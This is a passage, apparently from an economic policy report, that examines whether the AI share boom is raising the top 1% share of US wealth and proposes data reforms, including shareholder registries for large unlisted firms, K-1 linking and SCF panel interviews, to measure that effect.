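| JPMorgan's 30 stocks | $5.2 trillion | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All shares | $10.3 trillion | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The highest estimate is about six times the lowest. The 15% column is close to what households' other shares gained that year, so it attributes to AI only the amount by which AI companies outperformed those shares. The 0% column attributes AI companies' entire gain to AI, including any part due to Apple's phone profits. The last row has some support, because JPMorgan's economists think enthusiasm about AI may also be keeping the prices of other shares higher.

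*AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports that the top 1% held 51% of shares and mutual funds in the second quarter of 2026, 19 points more than their share of wealth. The gap for the richest tenth is also 19 points, because the 9% just below the top 1% own about 36% of both these assets and total wealth. A boom in AI shares therefore raises the top 1%'s share of wealth at the expense of the bottom 90%, and leaves the share of the 9% in between about the same.

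These estimates assume that AI shares have the same owners as other shares. The 87% comes from a DFA category that leaves out workplace retirement accounts, which are more widely held. Using 83% instead would cut every figure in the table by about a fifth. Neither list included Anthropic or OpenAI, and adding such unlisted companies would raise the figures.

Over a longer period, the choice of companies becomes a more serious problem. Sherwood News reports that JPMorgan's 30 stocks grew from 26% of the value of the S&P 500 in 2022 to about 44%. If they had only kept pace with the rest of the index, the index would be worth 24% less. Taking 24% off all household shares at the end of 2025 would lower the top 1%'s share of wealth by 1.9 points, which is probably more than that share rose in the DFA over those years. AI could have added more than the total rise if other forces were pulling the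 share down. But analysts tend to call a company an AI company partly because its shares have soared, and any list of recent winners will have beaten the market.

### A model of who can invest in private companies

Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist try to explain the rise in the top 1%'s share since 1979 by who can invest in unlisted companies. Their method has four steps:

1. Value listed companies' patents from their share prices. If a company worth $10 billion rises 0.5% more than the market when it receives a patent, the patent is worth roughly $50 million.
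2. Relate these values to six characteristics of the patents, such as how often later patents cite them, and use the relationship to value unlisted companies' patents.
3. Add up the values for each year and subtract spending on research and development.
4. Put the results into a model in which everyone earns the same return on ordinary investments, but only the top 1% also receive the gains from unlisted companies' inventions.

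In the model, the top 1%'s wealth grows faster than everyone else's by

extra growth = after-tax gains from unlisted companies' inventions ÷ top 1%'s wealth

By the end of the period, these gains came to about 1% of all household wealth a year. If the top 1% own a third of all wealth and receive all the gains, their wealth grows about three percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. Random gains and losses also move people into and out of the top 1%, which limits how far the group's share of wealth rises.

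The actual share rose 12.6 percentage points, from 23.2% in 1979 to 35.8% in 2015. The table shows how much of this increase the model reproduces under different assumptions.

| Who receives unlisted companies' gains | Rise in top 1% share (points) | Part of the actual rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% only | 8.8 | 70% |
| Top 5%, with less access below the top 1% | 7.0 | 56% |
| Top 10%, with less access below the top 1% | 6.4 | 51% |
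| Anyone with $1 million in 1979 dollars | 7.1 | 56% |
| Anyone with $1 million, not adjusted for inflation | 4.3 | 34% |
| Everyone, in proportion to wealth | 1.0 | 8% |

The headline range of half to two-thirds excludes the version with a $1 million cut-off that isn't adjusted for inflation. That version resembles the American rule on who may invest in private companies, and inflation has pushed many people outside the top 1% above the cut-off. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist conclude from this version's poor fit that the legal rule isn't what keeps people out. Their reasoning is partly circular, because they use the rise in inequality to decide who had access and then use access to explain the rise.

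In the Survey of Consumer Finances, the top 1% held between 54% and 70% of private business wealth in every survey from 1989 to 2022, with no clear trend. The assumption that only the top 1% can invest is therefore false, but the version of the model that lets the top 10% invest is close to the survey data and still explains half of the rise. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist think ownership of innovative companies is even more concentrated than the survey suggests, because much of the business wealth below the top is in businesses such as medical practices. That may be right for founders' stakes. But venture funds also invest for pension funds and universities, and listed companies own large stakes in start-ups, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. The model assigns all of the gains from these investments to the top 1%.

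The patent values are another weak point. Unlisted companies' share of the number of patents stayed at around 30% throughout, so the increase in their share of the value depends entirely on the estimates from step 2.

The data end in 2015, so the paper has no estimate for AI. Extending it to AI would be difficult because a lot of the most valuable AI work happens at Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose shares anyone can buy, and because an AI developer that keeps its methods secret has few patents to value. SpaceX and Anthropic, the sources of two of the largest private AI fortunes, also listed in 2026, which let ordinary investors buy their shares. In the model, any later gains would no longer be exclusive to the top 1%, though the largest percentage gains had already happened.

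### Comparing people and places

Researchers can estimate AI's effect on an outcome without a theory of why wealth became concentrated. They measure how much the outcome changed for a group that AI affects a lot, then subtract the change for a group that it affects little. This works if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, and if AI has no effect on the second group.

The best recent comparisons are of wages. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a comparison by Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok of the investment company Apollo, who used records of what people do with the AI model Claude to sort 321 occupations by exposure to AI. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points slower in the 11 most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, with no significant change in employment. The gap was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid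 quarter of workers and not significant for the highest-paid quarter. Researchers at IESE Business School, using data on 138 million workers, found that starting pay at exposed firms fell most for junior staff.

Both results suggest that AI is widening pay gaps, but 11 occupations is a small group, and something else could have held back their wages after 2023. Any effect on top income shares would also be tiny so far. Apollo puts the lost wages at $28 billion a year, about 0.1% of national income. If all of that became profit and a third of it went to the top 1%, their share of income would rise by about 0.04 percentage points.

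Exposure is also difficult to measure. Lichtenberg cites a St. Louis Fed working paper in which standard exposure scores explained only about half of the variation in AI use across occupations. The scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% did. Errors like this usually make a real effect look smaller, because some workers rated as exposed hardly use AI and some of the others use it a lot.

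Comparing wealth in California with wealth in the rest of the country would understate AI's effect, because people elsewhere also gain from AI. Boll and colleagues report that California's start-ups received 47.7% of American venture investment on average between 2006 and 2024, and 81.6% in the first half of 2026, mainly because of Anthropic and OpenAI. California's billionaires have also gained faster than others. But someone in Ohio with an index fund owns AI shares too, and Elon Musk lives in Texas, so subtracting the rest of the country's gains would remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Comparing countries has the same problem, because foreigners also own American shares.

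There seem to be no published comparisons that estimate AI's effect on top wealth shares. The wage studies can't provide that estimate, since most of the gains at the top come from owning stock.

### Other explanations for the rise

According to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026), the value of households' stocks rose 92% between the end of 2022 and mid-2026, from $38.6 trillion to $74 trillion, while the value of their homes rose 19%. Anything that makes stocks rise faster than houses will raise the top 1%'s share of wealth, whether or not it involves AI.

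Falling interest rates are now even less likely to be the main cause, because the yield on ten-year government bonds passed 5.30% around the start of October 2026, a level that Peck and Phillips say has been rare since 2002. High rates may still have raised the top share through the slow housing market that Zwick described.

Profits unrelated to AI are a more plausible cause. According to Lichtenberg, Morgan Stanley expects AI-related stocks to account for nearly 40% of the growth in S&P 500 companies' earnings in 2026 and 2027, which leaves more than 60% for other stocks. The bank also attributes the second-quarter jump in non-financial companies' profits mainly to higher prices.

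The July 2025 tax law has had little time to affect wealth through the taxes people pay. In Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist's simulations, keeping capital gains tax at its 1979 rate would have reduced the rise in the top 1%'s share by 1.2 points over 36 years, or about 0.03 points a year. A tax cut can raise share prices much faster, because investors value future profits after tax. But the law's immediate write-offs help companies that buy a lot of equipment, and many of the biggest buyers are building data centres. Some of the law's effect on share prices therefore exists only because of AI.

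Saving is too slow to explain a jump in the top 1%'s wealth share within a year. One percentage point of household wealth is about $1.9 trillion, or roughly 40% of the top 1%'s yearly pretax income in the PSZ series. They would have to save that much more than usual in a year to raise their share by a point. Over decades, though, a higher saving rate among the rich could raise their share substantially.

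Separate estimates of each cause's effect may not add up to the total. In Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist's model, the growing value of innovation alone raises the top share by 4.1 points, and the shift towards unlisted companies alone raises it by 2.7, but together they raise it by 8.8. The extra 2.0 points arise only when both happen, and there is no correct way to divide them between the two causes. The same problem arises in separating the effect of AI from that of a tax law that makes AI equipment cheaper.

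### Would the gains survive a crash?

The dot-com boom is the closest precedent. Boll and colleagues measure the wealth of the richest 0.0002% of American families as a percentage of GDP. This ratio rose from about 2% in the early 1980s to 23.5% in 2026, with peaks in 2000, 2007 and 2021. In California, where the 2000 peak was especially sharp, it reached 36%.

They conclude that the underlying trend doesn't depend on the stock market cycle. This seems right over four decades, but it also means AI can't account for all of the recent growth. American billionaires' wealth rose 103% between the end of 2022 and July 2026. The total wealth of the richest 0.0002% has grown 8.3% a year after inflation since 1982. At that pace, and assuming 3% inflation, it would have grown about 47% over those three and a half years. The remaining half or so of the growth could be due to AI, though starting from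 the low point of 2022 again exaggerates the growth.

The crash also changed who owned shares. In the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2024), the top 1% held 45.2% of households' shares and funds in early 2000 and 39.3% in the third quarter of 2001. Their portion was back above 46% by late 2004 and had reached 49% by 2007. The next richest 9% took longer to recover in dollars. The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th* (2026) shows their holdings falling 43% between early 2000 and early 2003 and not passing the old peak until 2006.

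A similar crash would reduce the top 1%'s share of wealth more now, because stocks made up 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% in early 2000. If all household stocks lost 43% of their value and nothing else changed, the top 1%'s share would fall from 32.5% to about 29%.

However, a crash doesn't erase the gains of shareholders who have already sold. Suppose a founder sells $1 billion of shares to index funds at the peak, and the shares then lose 80% of their value. She still has $1 billion, while the funds' investors hold shares worth $200 million. If many founders and early employees sell before prices fall, AI could leave wealth more concentrated even if the companies turn out to be worth little.

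If AI has a lasting effect, then even after a large fall in share prices, the top share should stay above its pre-boom level, and AI companies' profits and payouts should hold up. After 2000, it took several years to tell a collapse from an interruption. If AI shares crashed in 2027, the 2028 Survey of Consumer Finances would probably show the damage, but we might not know whether the top share had recovered until the 2031 survey.

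## Data that would settle the disagreements

Better data could shorten that wait, although some of the disputes are about definitions and no data would end them.

| Dispute | Missing fact | Data that would supply it | Who could collect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What interest rate do rich people earn? | Account balances | A year-end balance on the forms that report interest | Internal Revenue Service (IRS) |
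| Who owns shares that pay no dividends? | Names of shareholders | A yearly list of owners from each large corporation | IRS or a statistical agency |
| What are unlisted companies worth? | Prices of each class of share | Reports of funding rounds, share terms and option appraisals | Federal Reserve or Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) |
| Who receives partnerships' untaxed income? | Each partnership's real profit | Book profit on each partner's tax form | IRS |
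| Who hides business income? | Evasion inside partnerships | Random audits of partnerships | IRS |
| Should public spending or unrealized gains count as income? | None | None | Nobody |

The dispute over interest rates would be the easiest to narrow. American banks tell the IRS how much interest each customer earned, but not how much money is in the account. If the same form included the balance, researchers could calculate the rate (2% for $200 of interest on $10,000) instead of assuming one. Foreign banks already report the balances of their American customers, so the IRS can work out the return on a foreign deposit more easily than on a domestic one. Private funds would also have to list their bonds separately from their shares.

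### Following income through partnerships

Each year, a partnership files a Schedule K-1 with the IRS for every partner, showing that partner's share of the income. Cooper, McClelland and colleagues (2016), in *Business in the United States*, linked 25 million of these forms to 3.6 million partnership returns for 2011. Individuals made up 74% of the partners but received only 32% of the income directly. Another 26% went to other partnerships, so the researchers had to trace it to those partnerships' own partners, and often further.

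Partners who could not be classified received 20% of partnership income, and 15% came from circular structures, in which partnerships own parts of each other. Allowing for overlap, the two problems affected $200 billion, or 30% of the total.

Circular ownership sounds hopeless, but algebra can handle simple cases. Suppose Ann owns half of partnership A, and partnership B owns the other half. Ben owns 80% of B, and A owns the remaining 20%. If a is Ann's final stake in A and b is her final stake in B, then:

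a = 0.5 + 0.5b and b = 0.2a, so a = 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 55.6%

Ben has the other 44.4%. The same calculation works for thousands of partnerships if every partner has a fixed percentage, but many partners don't. A partnership can give one partner most of the capital gains and another most of the depreciation, so there may be no single percentage to put in the equation. Cooper and colleagues could often see who received circular income but not which business had earned it. This matters for estimating wealth, because a stake in a property company and a stake in a law firm need very different multiples.

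Trusts add a problem that better records would not solve. If a trust keeps its income and pays its own tax, and its beneficiaries include grandchildren not yet born, researchers still have to define whose wealth it is.

*Where in the World Does Partnership Income Go?* (Love, 2026) traces 99% of reported partnership income to its final destination, closing most of the gap left by earlier work. More than $1 trillion went to foreign owners between 2011 and 2019, mostly in tax havens. But the final destination is often a company rather than a person. If an American doctor invests in a start-up through a Cayman Islands fund, the start-up's K-1 may list only the fund.

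### What the IRS knows about foreign accounts

A second set of forms could sometimes identify the doctor. Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), foreign banks and investment funds must report their American customers to the IRS or lose 30% of certain income from the United States. *The Offshore World According to FATCA* (Johannesen, Reck and colleagues, 2023) used these reports to estimate that 1.5 million American taxpayers had about $4 trillion in foreign accounts in 2018, almost half of it in tax havens. The total was roughly 5% of households' financial assets.

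More than 60% of people in the top 0.01% by income had a foreign account, and the group held around 30% of the money. But for almost 40% of the assets, about $1.6 trillion, the report had no taxpayer number or one that did not clearly match anybody. If those assets are distributed like the rest, the top 0.01% own about $0.5 trillion of them.

Enforcing the requirement for taxpayer numbers would therefore help more than creating a new form. The IRS could then match the Cayman fund on a K-1 to the fund's own report of its American investors. The gap probably matters more for investors in venture funds than for AI founders, who mostly hold their shares directly or through American trusts.

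### The federal register of owners

C-corporations are harder to trace to their owners than partnerships because they don't send K-1s. Piketty and colleagues note that researchers generally cannot link C-corporations to their shareholders, even with the government's internal tax data. A company has to report who receives its dividends, but a start-up that pays none may never tell the IRS who its shareholders are.

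The U.S. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to create a register of company owners, and the reporting rule took effect in 2024. But FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in a rule that took effect on 14 August 2026. FinCEN will also delete what Americans have already reported, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

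Foreign companies registered in the United States still have to report to the register, but only about their foreign owners. The register therefore now covers almost nobody whose wealth counts toward the share held by the richest Americans.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that they want a federal court in Oregon to strike down both rules and argue that the deletion would break the law on keeping federal records. FinCEN has not said when the deletion will be complete.

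The original register, though, would have been poorly suited to measuring wealth. It was designed to catch money launderers, so companies had to report who controlled them or owned at least 25% of them, but not the size of each stake. It exempted most companies with more than 20 employees and $5 million in sales, which would have excluded every large AI developer. Even without that exemption, a founder with 2% of the shares would have appeared only if she also ran the company.

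The US ownership filings that FinCEN dropped would have helped statisticians mainly by identifying the people behind small shell companies, including some of the partners that Cooper and colleagues could not classify. Banks must still ask who owns a business when it opens an account, according to PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings*, but the answers stay with thousands of separate banks.

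### A yearly report from large unlisted companies

Piketty and colleagues call a comprehensive shareholder registry the most important improvement for measuring American income inequality. It would link every business to the people who ultimately own it. The registry would settle much of the argument about retained profits, and it would help even more with measuring wealth.

A version limited to the largest unlisted corporations would be far cheaper and would capture most AI fortunes. Each company would report once a year:

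- every holder's taxpayer number, with the number and class of shares
- options and unvested stock, with exercise prices and vesting dates
- the rights of each class, especially who gets paid first in a sale
- the price in the latest funding round and in any sale by employees
- the latest appraisal for stock options.

Large start-ups already keep these records, since they cannot issue shares or run an option plan without them. They also report some of the information to the government. Companies that raise money privately usually tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form D how much they raised, but not the price per share. When employees exercise one common type of option, the company reports the shares' market value to the IRS. Adding the price and the number of shares to Form D would be a small change.

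An agency could then publish a low total and a high total instead of choosing one. The company in the earlier example has 10 billion shares and a funding-round price of $90 per share. If its appraiser values the common shares at $65 each, the founder's 200 million shares are worth $13 billion in the low total and $18 billion in the high one. That range is wide, but the current method counts the whole company as about $67.5 billion in the national total, when investors value it at $900 billion.

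The cost would depend on how many companies have to report. According to PPC Land, FinCEN estimated that reporting to its own register would cost from $82 for a company with simple ownership to $2,593 for one with complicated ownership. At those rates, the roughly 1.5 million private C-corporations would spend between $120 million and $3.9 billion a year, probably much nearer the lower figure because most have only a few owners. If only 1,000 companies had to report and each spent $100,000, the total would be $100 million.

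### Checking old estimates against later prices

Every valuation method could also face a regular test. Researchers would record what each method said a company was worth, wait until someone bought the company or it listed, and compare:

correction = (sale price ÷ earlier estimate) ÷ (change in the value of similar companies)

Suppose a method valued a company at $200 million, and a buyer paid $330 million for it two years later, after similar companies had risen 50% in value. The sale price was 1.65 times the estimate. Dividing by 1.5 to remove the general rise gives a correction of 1.1, so the estimate was about 10% too low.

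The test has to include companies that fail. For example, ten start-ups might be valued at $100 million each. Two then list at $400 million each, and the other eight close with nothing left. The ten were worth $800 million in total, so the estimates were 25% too high. Counting only the two listings would make the estimates look far too low. Researchers should therefore choose the companies first and then follow every one of them.

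The IRS could use information it already has to run a version of this for estates. When heirs sell an inherited business, they report the sale price and subtract the business's value at the time of death. Comparing the two, especially for sales soon after the death, would show how far executors' valuations fall below what buyers pay.

### Would a bigger survey help?

Interviewing more rich families for the Survey of Consumer Finances (SCF) would be an expensive way to detect an AI effect. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many interviews, because the error falls with the square root of the sample size. The 2022 survey included 1,304 interviews from its list of probably wealthy families. Quadrupling that would take 3,912 more interviews, and if 27% of those approached agreed, the Fed would have to approach about 14,500 additional families.

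That would cut the rough standard error of a change in the top 1%'s share from about 2 percentage points to 1, but a one-point rise would still be no bigger than the error.

Interviewing the same families again might achieve as much for less. If each survey has a standard error σ, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two surveys, then:

standard error of the change = σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

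If each survey samples different families, the correlation between the two surveys' errors, ρ, is about zero, and an error of 1.4 points in each survey becomes an error of 2 points in the change between them. Interviewing the same families again would make many of the errors repeat, and those would cancel when one survey is subtracted from the other. If ρ were 0.75, the error in the change would fall to 1 point, the same as from quadrupling the sample. The Fed would still need to add new families each time, or it would miss people who had just become rich.

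Neither design solves the problem of refusals. The cheapest improvement is probably to add questions about stock options, most of which the survey leaves out, and about stakes in AI companies, which it doesn't identify.

### Partnerships' real profits

The largest item in the dispute over pretax income is who receives partnerships' excess depreciation. The answer depends on how much value the assets really lost, which partnership returns don't report. The obvious substitute is book profit, the profit in the firm's own accounts. In the earlier example of a $10 million machine, a partner with 10% would receive a K-1 showing a tax loss of $400,000, and a second line would show book profit of $500,000.

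Piketty and colleagues cite Balkir and colleagues' finding that members of the *Forbes* 400 report large partnership losses for tax, while the same partnerships show book profits about as large as those losses. This supports assigning the untaxed income to partners, at least at the very top. Large partnerships already file a schedule that reconciles book and tax profit, so for them the new step would be to divide the book figure among the partners.

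Book profit doesn't depend on Congress's latest tax break. It can differ from economic profit, because a firm can misjudge how long its AI chips will last, but national statisticians already have the same problem.

Hidden income is a separate problem. Equitable Growth's *Tax avoidance among large complex partnerships in the United States* (2025) explains that partnerships lack the third-party reporting that discourages wage earners from underreporting income, so partners in effect report on themselves. According to Equitable Growth (2025), Ryan Hess and colleagues estimate that auditing complex partnerships more aggressively could return $20 for every $1 spent, about twice the return on simple partnerships and eight times the return on C-corporations.

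The IRS raises the most money by auditing suspicious returns, but estimating evasion across all partnerships requires a random sample. The IRS could give large partnerships a higher chance of selection and then weight the results, as the Fed does in the Survey of Consumer Finances. It would probably collect less per audit this way. These audits are a lower priority for studying AI because evasion has only a small effect on the trend in top shares.

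### Faster figures

Four statistical series try to show changes in the distribution of income or wealth without waiting for full tax data.

| Series | Usual delay | What it covers | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distributional Financial Accounts (DFA) | About 11 weeks after the quarter | US wealth, up to the top 0.1% | Extrapolates each group's gains from past patterns |
| Realtime Inequality | About a month after the quarter | US income and wealth, up to the top 0.01% | Mostly carries forward who owned what in older tax data |
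| BEA's distribution of personal income | A year or more | US personal income | Leaves out retained profits and capital gains |
| European Central Bank's wealth accounts | About five months after the quarter | Euro-area wealth, up to the top 5% | Relies on infrequent surveys that can miss the richest |

Realtime Inequality, a website by Saez, Zucman and the economist Thomas Blanchet, is the fastest because it updates when new GDP figures come out. But it achieves this speed by combining new totals with old information about people. If a new group of AI investors became rich, none of the four would directly show who they were until they appeared in later surveys, tax returns or lists of billionaires.

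The delays also make it hard to compare wealth with other statistics. *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators*, by Chakrabarti, Emanuel and colleagues, covers inflation through April 2026, but its wealth figures, which come from the DFA, stop at the end of 2025.

A frequently updated wealth series for the very richest people needs less modelling, since a statistician can value the stakes listed in SEC filings at each day's share prices. The yearly reports from unlisted companies would add owners whom no filing currently has to name. Each year, the statistician would revise the stakes to account for sales and gifts.

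### What Norway and Denmark can see

Norway has most of the ownership data that the United States lacks. Banks report people's balances to the tax authority, and companies send it a yearly list of their shareholders. Researchers can trace a person's stake in a business through a holding company. Piketty and colleagues also cite research that links firms to their owners in France, the Netherlands and Sweden.

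The Norwegian register would record our founder's 2% stake correctly but could undervalue it, because Norway uses book value for unlisted shares. If the company's accounts showed $100 billion of net assets, her stake would be valued at $2 billion instead of $18 billion, an understatement of 89%.

Denmark abolished its wealth tax in 1997, but banks and mortgage lenders still report customers' balances and debts. A country can therefore collect good wealth data without taxing wealth. The data have long been weakest for unlisted shares, because no bank holds them and can report a price. Data like Denmark's and Norway's would thus settle the American argument over interest rates fairly quickly, but would not settle the argument over how much start-ups are worth.

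### International proposals

A group of governments wants to create an International Panel on Inequality, which would assess research the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. A committee led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz proposed the idea during South Africa's G20 presidency. LSE's *Establishing an International Panel on Inequality* reports that South Africa, Spain, Brazil and Norway support it, and that its founding committee met in Geneva, Johannesburg and Barcelona between March and July 2026.

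The panel's organizers have discussed data quality and measurement, according to the Stone Center (2026), a research institute in New York. IASSW, an association of schools of social work, reported that leaders would hold an event on the panel at the United Nations on 23 September. South Africa's president also planned a motion in the General Assembly, and Digital Journal reported that the aim was to create the panel by the end of the year.

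The panel could push countries towards common definitions and might help researchers agree on which assumptions are reasonable, but it could not require a company in Delaware to report its shareholders.

A proposed global asset register would connect national records of companies, land and financial accounts so that investigators could follow a fortune across borders. It would depend on those records, and the United States is deleting some of its own.

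The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new international standard for national accounts in March 2025, and most countries plan to switch to it around 2029 or 2030. The standard gives more weight to figures after depreciation, which would help in measuring the labour share when companies buy a lot of short-lived chips. It also encourages countries to publish how income and wealth are distributed among households, but it cannot supply the missing data on who owns which assets.

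### Objections

FinCEN argued against its register mostly on grounds of cost. FinCEN (2025) had estimated that companies would spend $21.7 billion on initial reports in the first year and $3.3 billion a year after that, plus the cost of updates. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Commends FinCEN Interim Final Rule on Beneficial Ownership* (2025) put the savings for small businesses at $6.7 billion a year.

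These costs are large, but they come from requiring reports from millions of small firms, most of which matter very little for top wealth shares. They are a good reason to set a high reporting threshold, but a weaker reason to delete information that companies have already supplied. According to PPC Land, FinCEN thought that about 40% of the first-year costs had already been incurred. That implies businesses spent around $9 billion on reports, many of which the government now intends to erase.

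**Privacy.** The small-business lobby NFIB describes the reporting rules as invasive, and its *Major Win for Main Street* calls for the data to be destroyed. A statistical agency does not need to publish anyone's name, and it could replace taxpayer numbers with codes after linking the records. But the records could still leak. Some of what the public knows about billionaires' incomes comes from tax records that an IRS contractor stole. Even a table without names could reveal a family's wealth if it covered only a few families in one industry.

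The government could collect ownership data from companies through a separate statistical system, and it already has a working model. The Bureau of Economic Analysis requires American companies with large foreign owners to answer confidential surveys, and the law forbids using the answers for taxation or regulation. The government uses this model mainly for foreign investment.

If owners think a valuation will determine their tax bill, they have a reason to report a low one, as executors do when valuing an estate. After California's vote on a billionaire tax, founders probably wouldn't believe that a new register was only for statistics. A legal barrier between the statistical agency and the IRS would help, though a later Congress could remove it. Using prices that outside investors paid would also help, because they are harder to understate than appraisals.

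A government that dislikes a statistic can stop collecting it. Federal agencies were already losing access to the beneficial ownership register before the final rule. Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* reports that FinCEN was processing requests from 22 agencies in August 2025 and largely paused that work in December.

Other parts of the statistical system have come under pressure too. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, on the day of a weak jobs report. The government shutdown that autumn left the country without an unemployment rate for October. The IRS, which would have to carry out many of the improvements in this section, lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025.

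Dividing the work would make interference harder, though no design can fully protect data from a determined government. The Fed pays for its own surveys and doesn't depend on Congress for a yearly budget, so data on share prices would be safer there than in a small Treasury office. Fixed release dates and published methods would also make it obvious if someone changed or withheld a series.

### A minimum system

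If the goal is to find out whether AI is concentrating wealth, the most useful changes are, in order:

1. **A yearly report of owners, share classes and prices from the thousand or so largest unlisted corporations.** This addresses the biggest gaps for AI fortunes, who owns the shares and what they are worth, and it spares small businesses.
2. **Funding-round prices in the Fed's national totals.** Without this, the owners' names would be right but the DFA would still divide up a total that leaves out most of the value. The Fed could begin with prices that companies have already announced.
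3. **Routine linking of K-1s and foreign account reports.** Love (2023), in *Who Benefits from Partnership Flexibility?*, linked partnership returns into networks for 2011–2020, so the method exists. The IRS would have to repeat it every year and enforce the requirement for taxpayer numbers.
4. **Book profit on every large partnership's K-1s.** This would do most to narrow the dispute between PSZ and AS, and it would matter more if partnerships came to own many data centres.
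5. **Repeat interviews with rich families in the SCF, including questions about options.** The survey would provide a check that doesn't depend on tax forms or company reports.

Account balances on bank forms and random audits of partnerships would come next. They would settle older arguments but add little to what is known about AI.
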